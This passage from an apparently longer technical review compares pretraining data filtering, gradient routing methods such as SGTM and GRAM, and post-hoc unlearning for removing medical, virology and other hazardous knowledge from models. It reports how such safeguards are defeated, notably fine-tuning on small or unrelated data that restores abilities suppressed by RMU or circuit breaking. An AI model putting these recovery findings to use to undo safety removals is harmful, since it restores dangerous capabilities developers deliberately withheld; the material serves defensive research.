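where mₜ is 0 if token xₜ is medical and 1 otherwise. With removal, the program also replaces every medical token with a special placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences coherent but lets the model form some idea of the medical words from their context. Removal prevents that, at the price of text full of holes.

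Labelling billions of tokens by hand is impossible, and a word list won't do, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express another model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Many such features respond to a recognisable subject. The procedure was as follows:

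- They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google. One language model wrote a description of each feature and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical ones.
- They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were active at 4 or more standard deviations above their average.
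- They then extended each label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to catch the whole of a phrase like "insert the catheter" as well as its last word.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they used these labels to train a smaller classifier. It consists of two models with 224 million parameters each, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and a linear classifier on top. Its F1 score on web documents was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large.

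### Measuring ignorance in units of compute

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. They compared the models by compute slowdown, C_f / C_b, where C_f is the compute used to train a filtered model and C_b is the smaller amount an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text.

For the largest models, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The number of training tokens was proportional to model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary 22-million-parameter model, and the one trained with document filtering does about as well as an ordinary 330-million-parameter model.

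The slowdown measure makes differences look large because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the unfiltered models' loss is proportional to C^(−α), a slowdown of S means that the filtered model's loss is S^α times that of an unfiltered model of the same size. With an illustrative α of 0.1, a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a loss 1.4 times as high, and a slowdown of 7,000 to a loss 2.4 times as high. The 7,000 figure also seems to rest on extrapolation. The largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be well below the range tested. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but the gap between 30 and 7,000 is too wide to be an artefact of extrapolation.

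After some training on multiple-choice questions from other fields, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect scores in other subjects. In free answers to common health questions, the models with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal interpreted "cold" as a lack of heat.

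Some sampled answers from the model trained with document filtering fit the prediction that a filtered model keeps broad facts and loses details, though a few answers are only an illustration. Asked how adults get botulism, this model correctly linked it to contaminated food but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying and social media.

Glarou and Jaggi ran both kinds of filtering independently. They measured how much the loss on the correct answers to exam questions rose compared with an unfiltered model:

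| Parameters | Document filtering: medicine | Document filtering: biology | Token filtering: medicine | Token filtering: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

In these runs, token filtering removes about twice as much medical knowledge as document filtering, but also about twice as much biology. At each size, the loss in biology is between a quarter and a third of the loss in medicine, with nearly the same fraction for both methods. The harm to biology is larger than it appears from the exam scores. Rathi and Radford varied the strength of both filters and found that token filtering did less harm to biology for the same loss in medicine. These results are consistent with that finding, because a document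 filter strict enough to match token filtering might well have done more damage. General knowledge suffered much less, with a rise of at most 0.16 under either method.

### The boundary is wherever the classifier puts it

All these experiments removed the text that a classifier scored above some threshold, which can differ a good deal from the "medicine" or "hazardous biology" they are described as removing.

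Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes virology, neurology, human physiology and the pharmaceutical industry, but excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, public health and pregnancy. Few doctors would define medicine this way, and the definition follows mainly from the topics in the medical exams that Rathi and Radford used to test the models. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. In both cases the researchers fitted the category to an existing test, which makes success on the test more likely than if someone had defined the category independently. O'Brien and colleagues say that they did not try to specify a boundary for real use.

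O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted texts in a test set that included web documents, but only 44% of the texts it flagged were unwanted. Their classifier also errs heavily towards removal, because they set its threshold at 0.0105. It removed a document if it gave any part of it a probability above about 1% of being unwanted. The removed documents included a news story about oil prices and the Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament, both of which mention Covid. With a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier would have removed 2% of the annealing documents instead of 5%. The data don't establish either threshold as the correct boundary for hazardous biology.

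These mistakes did little visible harm, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. This makes sense for general knowledge, which a model can learn from many other documents. But a careless filter could remove most of what has been written about a small field closely related to the filtered topic.

Errors in the other direction matter more. Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by flipping its labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability a, and each label flips with probability r, the resulting error rate is

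1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Rathi and Radford's classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so flipping a tenth of its labels raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. They found that the compute slowdown falls steeply with the first additional errors and then levels off, so a filter loses much of its effect well before its labels become useless. The 11% is only the rate of disagreement with the sparse autoencoder's labels, which are noisy and depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose mostly by inspection.

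A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing much more text. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that this restores much of the filter's effect on medicine, and that larger models can recover most of the lost knowledge in the retain domain from the remaining text. But performance falls somewhat in all domains. Filtering that starts only after 40% of training is about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

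### When the labels are nearly perfect

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether better labels would solve these problems. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and databases already record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald and colleagues could therefore use the standard classification of viruses to decide which proteins to remove. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without any viral proteins, and others on data without narrower groups, such as proteins from viruses that infect humans.

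The boundary held on average, since filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008. The effect also grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for non-viral proteins.

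Within the forget domain, however, the damage was very uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the total decline in the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict viral sequences. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that predictions about mutations got worse. These predictions hardly changed for the influenza family, even though the filter had removed influenza proteins as thoroughly as the rest. That would be a serious gap if influenza were the main concern. The main reason for the unevenness seems to be that the unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there.

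### Relevance is a proxy for influence

Even a perfect label describes only what a text is about, but developers care about what a model learns from it. Rathi and Radford say that their classifier detects relevance to medical knowledge, which they use as a proxy for influence on medical ability. Filtering by topic therefore removes some medical text that teaches the model nothing it could use, and keeps some text that contains no medical knowledge but still makes the model better at medicine. Glarou and Jaggi make the same point about more refined data selection methods, which still only estimate what the finished model will have learned from the remaining text.

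Filtering works best when a few recognisable documents carry the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why it works for scientific facts but does poorly with toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn without precise information. They tested a model that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. When the prompt included a handful of example answers, this model complied with harmful requests more readily than its unfiltered counterpart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

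A more direct approach would be to estimate how much each piece of text contributes to the unwanted ability and filter by that estimate. Rathi and Radford propose this as future work, as do Chen and colleagues. The boundary would then follow the model's learning more closely, but it might no longer match any category people have a name for.

It is also unclear how well topic filters will work in larger models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models that learn more from each example will need increasingly extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might acquire a dangerous ability from the few samples a filter misses. In their own experiments and those of Maiwald and colleagues, however, filtering was more effective at each larger model size, though the largest models had only 1.8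 billion and 3 billion parameters, respectively.

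## Experiments that route gradients into removable parameters

Gradient routing uses the same kind of labels as filtering, but to decide which parameters learn from a text rather than whether the model learns from it at all. If developers keep a copy of the model from before they ablate the parameters trained on the forget domain, one training run produces versions with and without knowledge of that domain.

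### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Before training, split the parameters into two groups: θ_forget, which developers will later delete, and θ_retain, which they will keep.
2. Label the training text as belonging to the forget domain or not.
3. For each batch of text, let the whole network make its predictions, and compute the loss and the gradient as usual.
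4. If the batch comes from the forget domain, set the gradient to zero for every parameter in θ_retain, so that only θ_forget changes.
5. After training, set θ_forget to zero.

The update rule becomes

θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ ∇L)

where m contains a 1 for each parameter that may learn from the current batch and a 0 for each that may not, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The masking itself takes very little compute.

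Step 3 uses the whole network, including the parameters that stay fixed. θ_forget can therefore draw on the grammar and general knowledge in θ_retain and only has to add what is specific to the forget domain. Older modular designs such as DEMix give each domain its own block and run only that block on the domain's text, so each block has to relearn many of the basics.

Cloud and colleagues define the method more generally. To compute a gradient, a program works backwards from the loss. For each intermediate value v in the network, it adds up the effects that v has on the loss through the values u computed directly from it. Gradient routing gives each of these paths a weight α that depends on the training example:

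∂L/∂v = Σ_u α_(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

If every weight α is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks learning along a path, and a negative weight reverses it, so updates to the parameters that receive gradients through that path make the prediction worse.

### The first results in language models

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately using many hidden units called neurons. Cloud and colleagues routed forbidden knowledge into MLP neurons. They had also tried attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, but deleting those did a lot of damage to the rest of the model.

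Their first language model had 28 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. The forget domain was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five MLP layers, routed gradients from the forget domain to them, and deleted them after training. The strength of the routing depended on the word. "Tree" got the strongest routing, "the" got none, and "bird", which is about four times as common in stories with trees as in the others, got an intermediate amount. For "tree", the gradient weight on the original neurons was −0.75, so training taught the new neurons to predict the word and pushed the original ones away from predicting it.

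Deleting the neurons raised the loss on stories about trees. Deleting the same extra neurons from a control model trained without routing had little effect, so the routing caused the increase. But the deletion also hurt performance on other stories, especially when the researchers had routed more data. Even after brief retraining on 64 ordinary stories, the model wrote "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the missing word is presumably "tree". With complete labels, plain filtering worked better here because it removed the knowledge more robustly and left the model's English intact.

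Preliminary measurements eased Cloud and colleagues' concern that the method might only suppress the routed words. The routed model was worse than a model trained on filtered data at predicting the *other* words in stories about trees, and slightly better at predicting the routed words.

They then applied gradient routing to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages plus about half of the papers that accompany WMDP-Bio. They routed the gradients from just 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "herpes" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so the immediate damage was larger outside the forget domain.

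Most of this damage was easy to repair. Cloud and colleagues trained the model for 32 steps on web pages and then, as a test of robustness, briefly on two virology papers. Afterwards, the loss on web pages was only 0.03 above its original level, while the loss on virology papers was still 0.18 above. Leaving out the 20 routed tokens barely changes the second figure, so the damage extended beyond those tokens. This is decent evidence that the method can localise a subject in a larger model, but the lasting effect was small, and there was no filtered model of the same size for comparison.

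Cloud and colleagues also say results depend heavily on which data to route, where to route it, and what weights to use. They compare choosing these settings to designing a network's architecture, which people do largely by intuition and small trials.

### Selective GradienT Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called Selective GradienT Masking, or SGTM, which makes two main changes to the original method.

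The first is to mask the gradients of parameters instead of the gradients of activations. To see why this matters, consider one MLP layer. It multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, applies a simple function σ to get the values of the hidden units, and multiplies these by a second matrix W₂:

h = σ(W₁x), y = W₂h

Cloud and colleagues placed their mask on h, so for a forbidden token the program sets ∂L/∂h to zero for the ordinary hidden units. This has two drawbacks:

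- It blocks too little. The gradient for W₂ is (∂L/∂y)hᵀ, which doesn't contain ∂L/∂h at all. All of W₂ therefore keeps learning from forbidden text, including the part that developers will keep.
- It also blocks too much. Every earlier layer receives part of its gradient through h. With most of ∂L/∂h set to zero, those layers get a distorted signal about how to lower the loss.

SGTM computes the full gradient and then discards the entries for θ_retain. The parameters in θ_forget get exactly the update they would get in ordinary training, and those in θ_retain don't change. Shilov and colleagues also apply the mask in every layer, whereas the original method let some layers train on all the data.

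The second change concerns ordinary text. For some of the text outside the forget domain, SGTM sets θ_forget to zero while the model makes its predictions. This gives the rest of the network practice at working without the parameters it will lose, which should prevent the kind of jump in loss that Cloud and colleagues had to repair. It doesn't have to happen on all the ordinary text, so SGTM uses three groups of data:

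| Text | While predicting | While learning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | Whole network active | Only θ_forget changes |
| Labelled as retain domain | θ_forget set to zero | Only θ_retain changes |
| Unlabelled | Whole network active | Everything changes |

The third group also lets a developer leave uncertain cases unlabelled. Absorption determines what happens to any forbidden text among them.

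### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They assigned each article to the highest-scoring of 64 topics from an existing Wikipedia classifier. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They labelled a random tenth of the other articles as retain domain and left the rest unlabelled. In each of the model's 16 blocks, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology.

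The study compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which probably contain a good deal of biology. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more of the remaining text.

The results are easiest to understand as compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model needs only 5% of the full training compute to predict that subject equally well. Rathi and Radford would call this a 20-fold slowdown.

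| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM, after ablation | 99% | 38% | 5% to 6% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the ordinary one, because they trained on other subjects in place of biology. SGTM doesn't have this advantage, since the model still trains on the biology articles. Shilov and colleagues report its penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

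SGTM removed the most biology and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. That is possible because articles on medicine or the environment also contain some biology, and SGTM seems to direct part of it to the removable parameters. Going from 95% to 99% means going from a 20-fold to a 100-fold slowdown. The 99% figure is slightly less certain because Shilov and colleagues had to extrapolate a little below their smallest ordinary comparison model, which used 1.8% of the full compute.

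The weak filter damaged the neighbouring subjects far less, with a penalty of 7% compared with 38%. A developer who wants a useful medical assistant and can tolerate a little leftover biology knowledge might well prefer it. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering looks practical in this experiment. They argue for SGTM because they worry, as Rathi and Radford do, about what larger models could learn from the passages a filter misses.

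They also checked whether SGTM had simply produced a worse model. At any level of loss on the retain domain, including the neighbouring subjects, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter. So a filtered model that stopped training early enough to match SGTM's loss on medicine would still have a lower loss on biology.

Deleting parameters can also drive the probabilities of a few tokens close to zero, which raises the loss and exaggerates how much knowledge was removed. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues added one adjustable number per vocabulary token to every trained model before measuring its loss. SGTM's loss was still higher, and the increase was spread over many biology tokens instead of coming from a few extreme ones.

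The original form of gradient routing did poorly in the same test. Its losses at the end of training were only about as low as the weak filter's after a fifth of its training. SGTM with some masks removed was better at general knowledge but had a worse trade-off overall. When Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with military and warfare articles as the forget domain, the pattern was much the same as for biology.

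### Whether the model learned the biology first

In the Wikipedia experiment, the SGTM model had learned biology poorly even before ablation, with an 85% compute penalty on the subject. This was probably because biology articles could change only a very small part of the network. The experiment is therefore only a partial example of how gradient routing differs in principle from filtering, since the model is supposed to learn the forbidden subject before ablation removes it.

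By a rough calculation, restricted learning caused about two fifths of the damage to the model's biology performance, and ablation caused the rest. Restricted learning reduced the model's effective compute from 100% of the baseline's to 15%, and ablation reduced it from 15% to 1%. The calculation measures damage as the change in log loss, which is proportional to the change in log compute because Shilov and colleagues fitted loss as a power of compute.

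Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version with four times as many MLP units for biology. It let biology articles update the second MLP matrix and the embeddings (the parameters that represent individual tokens) throughout the network. Before ablation, this model had a penalty of only 30% on biology and was close to the ordinary model on everything else. After ablation, the penalty on biology was 88%. By the same calculation, the ablation accounts for about five sixths of the damage. The looser version comes much closer to learning a subject and then removing it, but it leaves more biology behind than either filter. Developers who only want a safe model have little reason to accept that, but it makes more sense for those who also want to offer the complete model to people they trust.

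### GRAM and models with several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for producing models with every combination of a set of subjects from one training run. A biosecurity laboratory might need a model that knows virology, and a security company might need one that knows about cyberattacks, but most users need neither. With filtering, a developer would have to train a separate model for each combination.

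GRAM adds several small modules to each MLP layer, one for each restricted domain. The original MLP, which Roland and colleagues call the core, is always active. The output of the layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, each other Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. Labels decide which modules are on during training. This differs from a mixture-of-experts model, in which the network learns for itself which modules to use for each token.

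When the model trains on a restricted domain such as virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Every virology batch updates the module, but in the main experiments each batch had only a 0.5 probability of also updating the core, which every user would get. When the model trains on general text, the modules are usually off, so the core learns to work without them, much as in SGTM. In a fifth of these batches, GRAM switches on one random module so that the core also learns to work with a module present.

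Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, varied the probability that text on a topic meant for removal would also update the core, and found a steady trade-off. At zero, the model did worse on both general text and the topics it was meant to keep. At one, it did well on both, but deleting a module removed much less knowledge. SGTM's default is at the strict end, near zero, which helps explain why its model learned so little biology in the first place.

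### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main test used models with 800 million parameters. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in an uncommon programming language, Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or a quarter of 1% of the total. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that the model couldn't do badly on virology just because it had never seen a paper.

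Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which measures much the same thing as a compute penalty but in the opposite direction. They find the point in the ordinary model's training at which it had the same loss as the model they are testing, and divide by the length of the whole run:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needed to reach this loss) / (steps in its full run)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the ordinary one, and a low ratio in a removed domain means the removal succeeded. These figures come from partway through a single run, so they aren't directly comparable with Shilov and colleagues' penalties, which come from smaller models trained to completion.

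GRAM's performance was close to that of five separately filtered models on general text, on the domains it kept and on those it removed, and training it took about a fifth of their total compute. Unlike SGTM's default version, it clearly learned the restricted subjects. With a module switched on, it performed about as well in that module's domain as the ordinary model did. Roland and colleagues also restored the ability by gradually turning a module up from zero to full strength, which left general performance unchanged. This is good evidence that the module holds much of what the model needs for the subject.

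But a model that matches a filtered one can still know something about the removed domains. In a smaller comparison at 200 million parameters, with a single run of each method, the ratio for removed domains was 0.69, meaning that the model without the relevant modules predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model that had completed 69% of its training. Much of this ability probably comes from ordinary English and general science, which make up most of the words in a virology paper and which the core learns from other text. Filtered models learn these too, so the ratio is more useful for comparing GRAM with filtering than for judging how dangerous the remaining knowledge is.

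In example sentences from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, deleting the module mainly raised the loss on words such as "viral", "attack" and "scission", as intended, and hardly affected the grammar around them. Roland and colleagues chose these sentences to illustrate the effect, so the examples can't show how consistent it is.

When all the labels were correct, gradient routing during pretraining had no clear advantage over a simpler method that adds the restricted knowledge afterwards. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each restricted domain. Deleting an adapter leaves a model that was never trained on that domain. By contrast, an unlearning method called MaxEnt suppressed the restricted domains but lost most of its effect after fine-tuning.

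GRAM did better than the adapters when several domains were switched on together. With all four modules active, it predicted virology as well as it did with only the virology module active, although it had never trained with all four on. The adapters interfered with one another and did worse in every domain. Four modules that combine freely give 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model, which would take 16 training runs to produce by filtering.

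### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes. The smallest model had 50 million parameters and was trained on about 1 billion tokens of general text, and the largest had 5 billion parameters and was trained on 99 billion. The amount of restricted data stayed at 1% of the amount of general data. At each size they compared GRAM, the adapters and a model trained only on general text and virology.

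Both GRAM and the adapters stayed close to the filtered model throughout. The gap between these models and the ordinary one widened with size in the removed domains and stayed small on general text. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves in any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do without the restricted text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further progress comes from learning the subject itself. In the filtering experiments, removal also had a greater effect on larger models.

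At 5 billion parameters, GRAM broke the trend by doing unexpectedly well in virology, the domain it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues trace this to a programming detail that shows how easily routing can go wrong. Large training runs often add up the gradients from several small batches before updating the parameters. In the runs below 5 billion parameters, gradients from general text entered the modules' sums and diluted what the modules learned about their own subjects. To compensate, the researchers showed the model restricted text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they fixed the mixing but kept the extra restricted text.

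They tested the fix separately at 200 million parameters, without the extra text. It raised the compute ratio for retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed the ratio for removed domains, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. So the error seems to have affected how well the modules learned their subjects much more than how well deleting a module removed its subject. The result also means that the smaller models' good performance in retained domains depended partly on extra exposure to those domains. The evidence for the largest models is also more limited, with only one run per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters.

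Nobody has shown that the method works in the largest commercial models, or that the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a blog post, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues call the research preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used the method in its production models.

### Separating concepts in image models

A related method for image generators is meant to keep the harmless part of what a model learns from forbidden examples. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, point out that a picture of a rifle also contains useful information about light, materials and composition, which is lost if a filter removes the picture.

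Their models have separate attention branches for permitted concepts, restricted concepts and shared information. A language model splits each caption before training. For an image of a dark rifle lying on sand, the restricted branch receives a caption mentioning only a rifle, and the shared branch receives one about a dark object on sand. After training, developers detach the restricted branch. The method relies on the split captions to encourage each branch to learn its own part, whereas SGTM masks gradients within a common set of parameters. The rest of the network learns from every image.

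In the first large test, the permitted concepts were 131 kinds of dog and related animals from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and the other 869 classes were restricted. A classifier then checked whether the generated images showed what the prompt had asked for. These are the results for the newer of two architectures:

| Model | Permitted concepts generated correctly | Restricted concepts generated correctly |
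|---|---|---|
| Trained on permitted images only | 79% | 0% |
| Trained on all images | 83% | 56% |
| Pristine, restricted branch detached | 91% | 0% |
| Pristine, restricted branch in use | 0% | 62% |

The last row shows that the model had learned the restricted concepts and could draw them when it had the right branch. Sundara Rajan and colleagues also added the branches to a model that had already finished ordinary training, then retrained it on all the data. This worked somewhat less well than having the branches from the start.

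They also built a version modelled on GRAM, with a removable MLP module and no split captions. It generated 85% of permitted concepts correctly and 1% of restricted ones. By this measure, the split captions mainly improved the permitted images, since both designs almost eliminated the restricted ones. Because this version only loosely imitates GRAM, the comparison is weak evidence of how GRAM itself would perform on images.

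The shared branch seems to pass on useful knowledge. Sundara Rajan and colleagues prompted the models for images of dogs made of materials, such as bronze, that were common in the restricted images and rare in the permitted ones. On a score for getting both the animal and the material right, the model trained only on permitted images reached 0.69, Pristine reached 0.74, and the model trained on all images reached 0.77.

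The separation was less complete on a larger and more varied collection of web images. The 11 restricted categories included weapons, copyrighted characters and children, and about 38% of the images contained at least one of them. When asked for a restricted concept, the model trained on everything produced it 56% of the time, Pristine 13% and the filtered model 6%. Pristine recovered about three fifths of the quality lost to filtering on one benchmark and less than a third on another. Some of the restricted knowledge probably ended up in the shared parts of the network, since nothing prevented those parts from learning it.

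## Tests of recovery by fine-tuning

A model can do badly at virology because the knowledge is absent, meaning the model never stored it, or because the knowledge is suppressed, meaning it remains in weights that no longer affect the model's answers. Both kinds of model can score equally badly on an exam, but further training often reveals the difference. A small change to the weights may be enough to bring suppressed knowledge back, while a model has to learn absent knowledge from the new text.

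### How researchers measure recovery

Researchers fine-tune a model on text from the forget domain and test it on other text from that domain, so memorising the training text doesn't help much. Some count the tokens the model needs to catch up with an ordinary model that trained on everything. If θₜ stands for the parameters after t tokens of fine-tuning, the cost of recovery is

T = the smallest t for which L_forget(θₜ) ≤ L_forget(θ_ordinary)

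Others fix the amount of fine-tuning in advance and measure how much of the ability returns.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Fine-tuning text | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens of biology papers | WMDP-Bio score | Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, far longer than circuit breaking |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology mixed with other text | Ordinary model's loss on biology | RMU 13 million tokens, weak filter 85 million, strict filter 92 million, SGTM 92 million |
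| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | PubMed, a collection of medical papers | Unfiltered model's loss on medical text | RMU needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than document filtering and 13 times fewer than token removal |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | About 0.5 million tokens from each removed domain | Best loss reached on that domain | GRAM stayed close to filtering, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect |
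| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | PubMed | Unfiltered model's loss on PubMed | Document filtering 0.10 million tokens, suppression during pretraining 2.09 million |

In every study, interventions during pretraining withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning applied to a finished model. A filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up in one experiment and 92 million in another. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers ran the tests, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

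### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The clearest evidence that unlearning suppresses knowledge comes from fine-tuning on text unrelated to the forget domain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, and the model's score on WMDP-Bio went back up. The filtered models' scores didn't change, so the articles evidently didn't teach the missing biology, and the model with circuit breaking must have retained it.

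RMU has the same weakness. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an RMU-treated model on as few as 10 unrelated examples restores most of its hazardous abilities. It also describes a possible reason, from research on negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model to make forbidden text less likely. NPO leaves the weights at a sharp minimum, where a small change to them undoes the unlearning, and almost any further training changes them at least that much.

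O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the harmful material itself, making two passes through the biology papers that accompany WMDP, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They did this four times for each model, twice updating all the parameters and twice training only small adapters. The filtered models consistently resisted better than the models with circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement over earlier safeguards at more than tenfold, since those typically fail within a few hundred steps. However, Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover some of the knowledge when an attacker has enough data.

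O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by searching for changes to the activations that would make a model answer a set of practice questions correctly. Surprisingly, the same changes also raised its score on other multiple-choice questions, but they failed when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the attack let the model use tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would explain why it could help a model that didn't know the biology.

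They also tested how well the models could use information in the prompt, by writing 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and supplying the abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, but the models with circuit breaking did badly even though the abstract contained the answer. So filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to read about biology, whereas circuit breaking disrupts the processing of biological text. Combining the two methods makes up for the weaknesses of each, but every combination failed when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

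Most other unlearning methods do no better. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all performance on WMDP-Bio came back after 200 steps of fine-tuning with eight examples per step, and that none of the methods it tested prevented this recovery. It proposes applying the same unlearning update again after the fine-tuning, which takes little compute but only helps a company that keeps control of the weights.

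*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) is a partial exception. It tests a method that alters the less prominent components of a model's activations, against an attacker who has the original model and trains the altered one to reproduce its activations. Someone with the original model would have no need to do this, but the test is demanding. Unlearning by gradient ascent failed almost completely, while the new method lost much less of its effect. Some methods therefore suppress knowledge more robustly than others, and a comparison with a single weak unlearning method can exaggerate the benefit of intervening during pretraining.

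### Recovery after gradient routing

Gradient routing might behave more like unlearning, because the model trains on the forbidden text before developers delete some of its parameters. If some of the knowledge leaked into the remaining parameters, fine-tuning should bring it back quickly.

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on equal parts biology and other text, with about 260,000 tokens of biology in each step. The model treated with RMU caught up with the ordinary model in 50 steps. The SGTM and strictly filtered models each took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered model took 325. SGTM therefore needed 92 million tokens of biology, two thirds of the about 137 million in the original corpus. That looks much more like relearning the subject than recovering hidden knowledge.

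A generally worse model could also take longer to catch up. This can't explain the slow recovery of the filtered models, since they were slightly better than the ordinary model at general knowledge. But SGTM was slightly worse, so as a check, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the filtered models from earlier in training, when they were only as good as SGTM on the retain domain. In the later stages of fine-tuning, SGTM's loss converged with that of the undertrained model from the weak filter.

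SGTM's poorer general performance therefore probably explains part of its 25-step lead over the weak filter. It is a much weaker explanation for SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU, because the weak filter had nearly the same advantage without any general loss. SGTM's model had also learned biology poorly before ablation, so the test provides less evidence about how easily fine-tuning recovers knowledge that a model learned well and then lost through ablation.

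Roland and colleagues provide some evidence on that point, because their GRAM modules learned the restricted subjects well. After deleting the modules, they fine-tuned the model on 512 passages from each removed domain and kept the version with the lowest loss. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens, but the GRAM model remained close to one trained on filtered data. So a network can learn a subject and still lose it robustly, provided training confined the subject to parameters that developers can delete.

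### Why the advantage over unlearning varies

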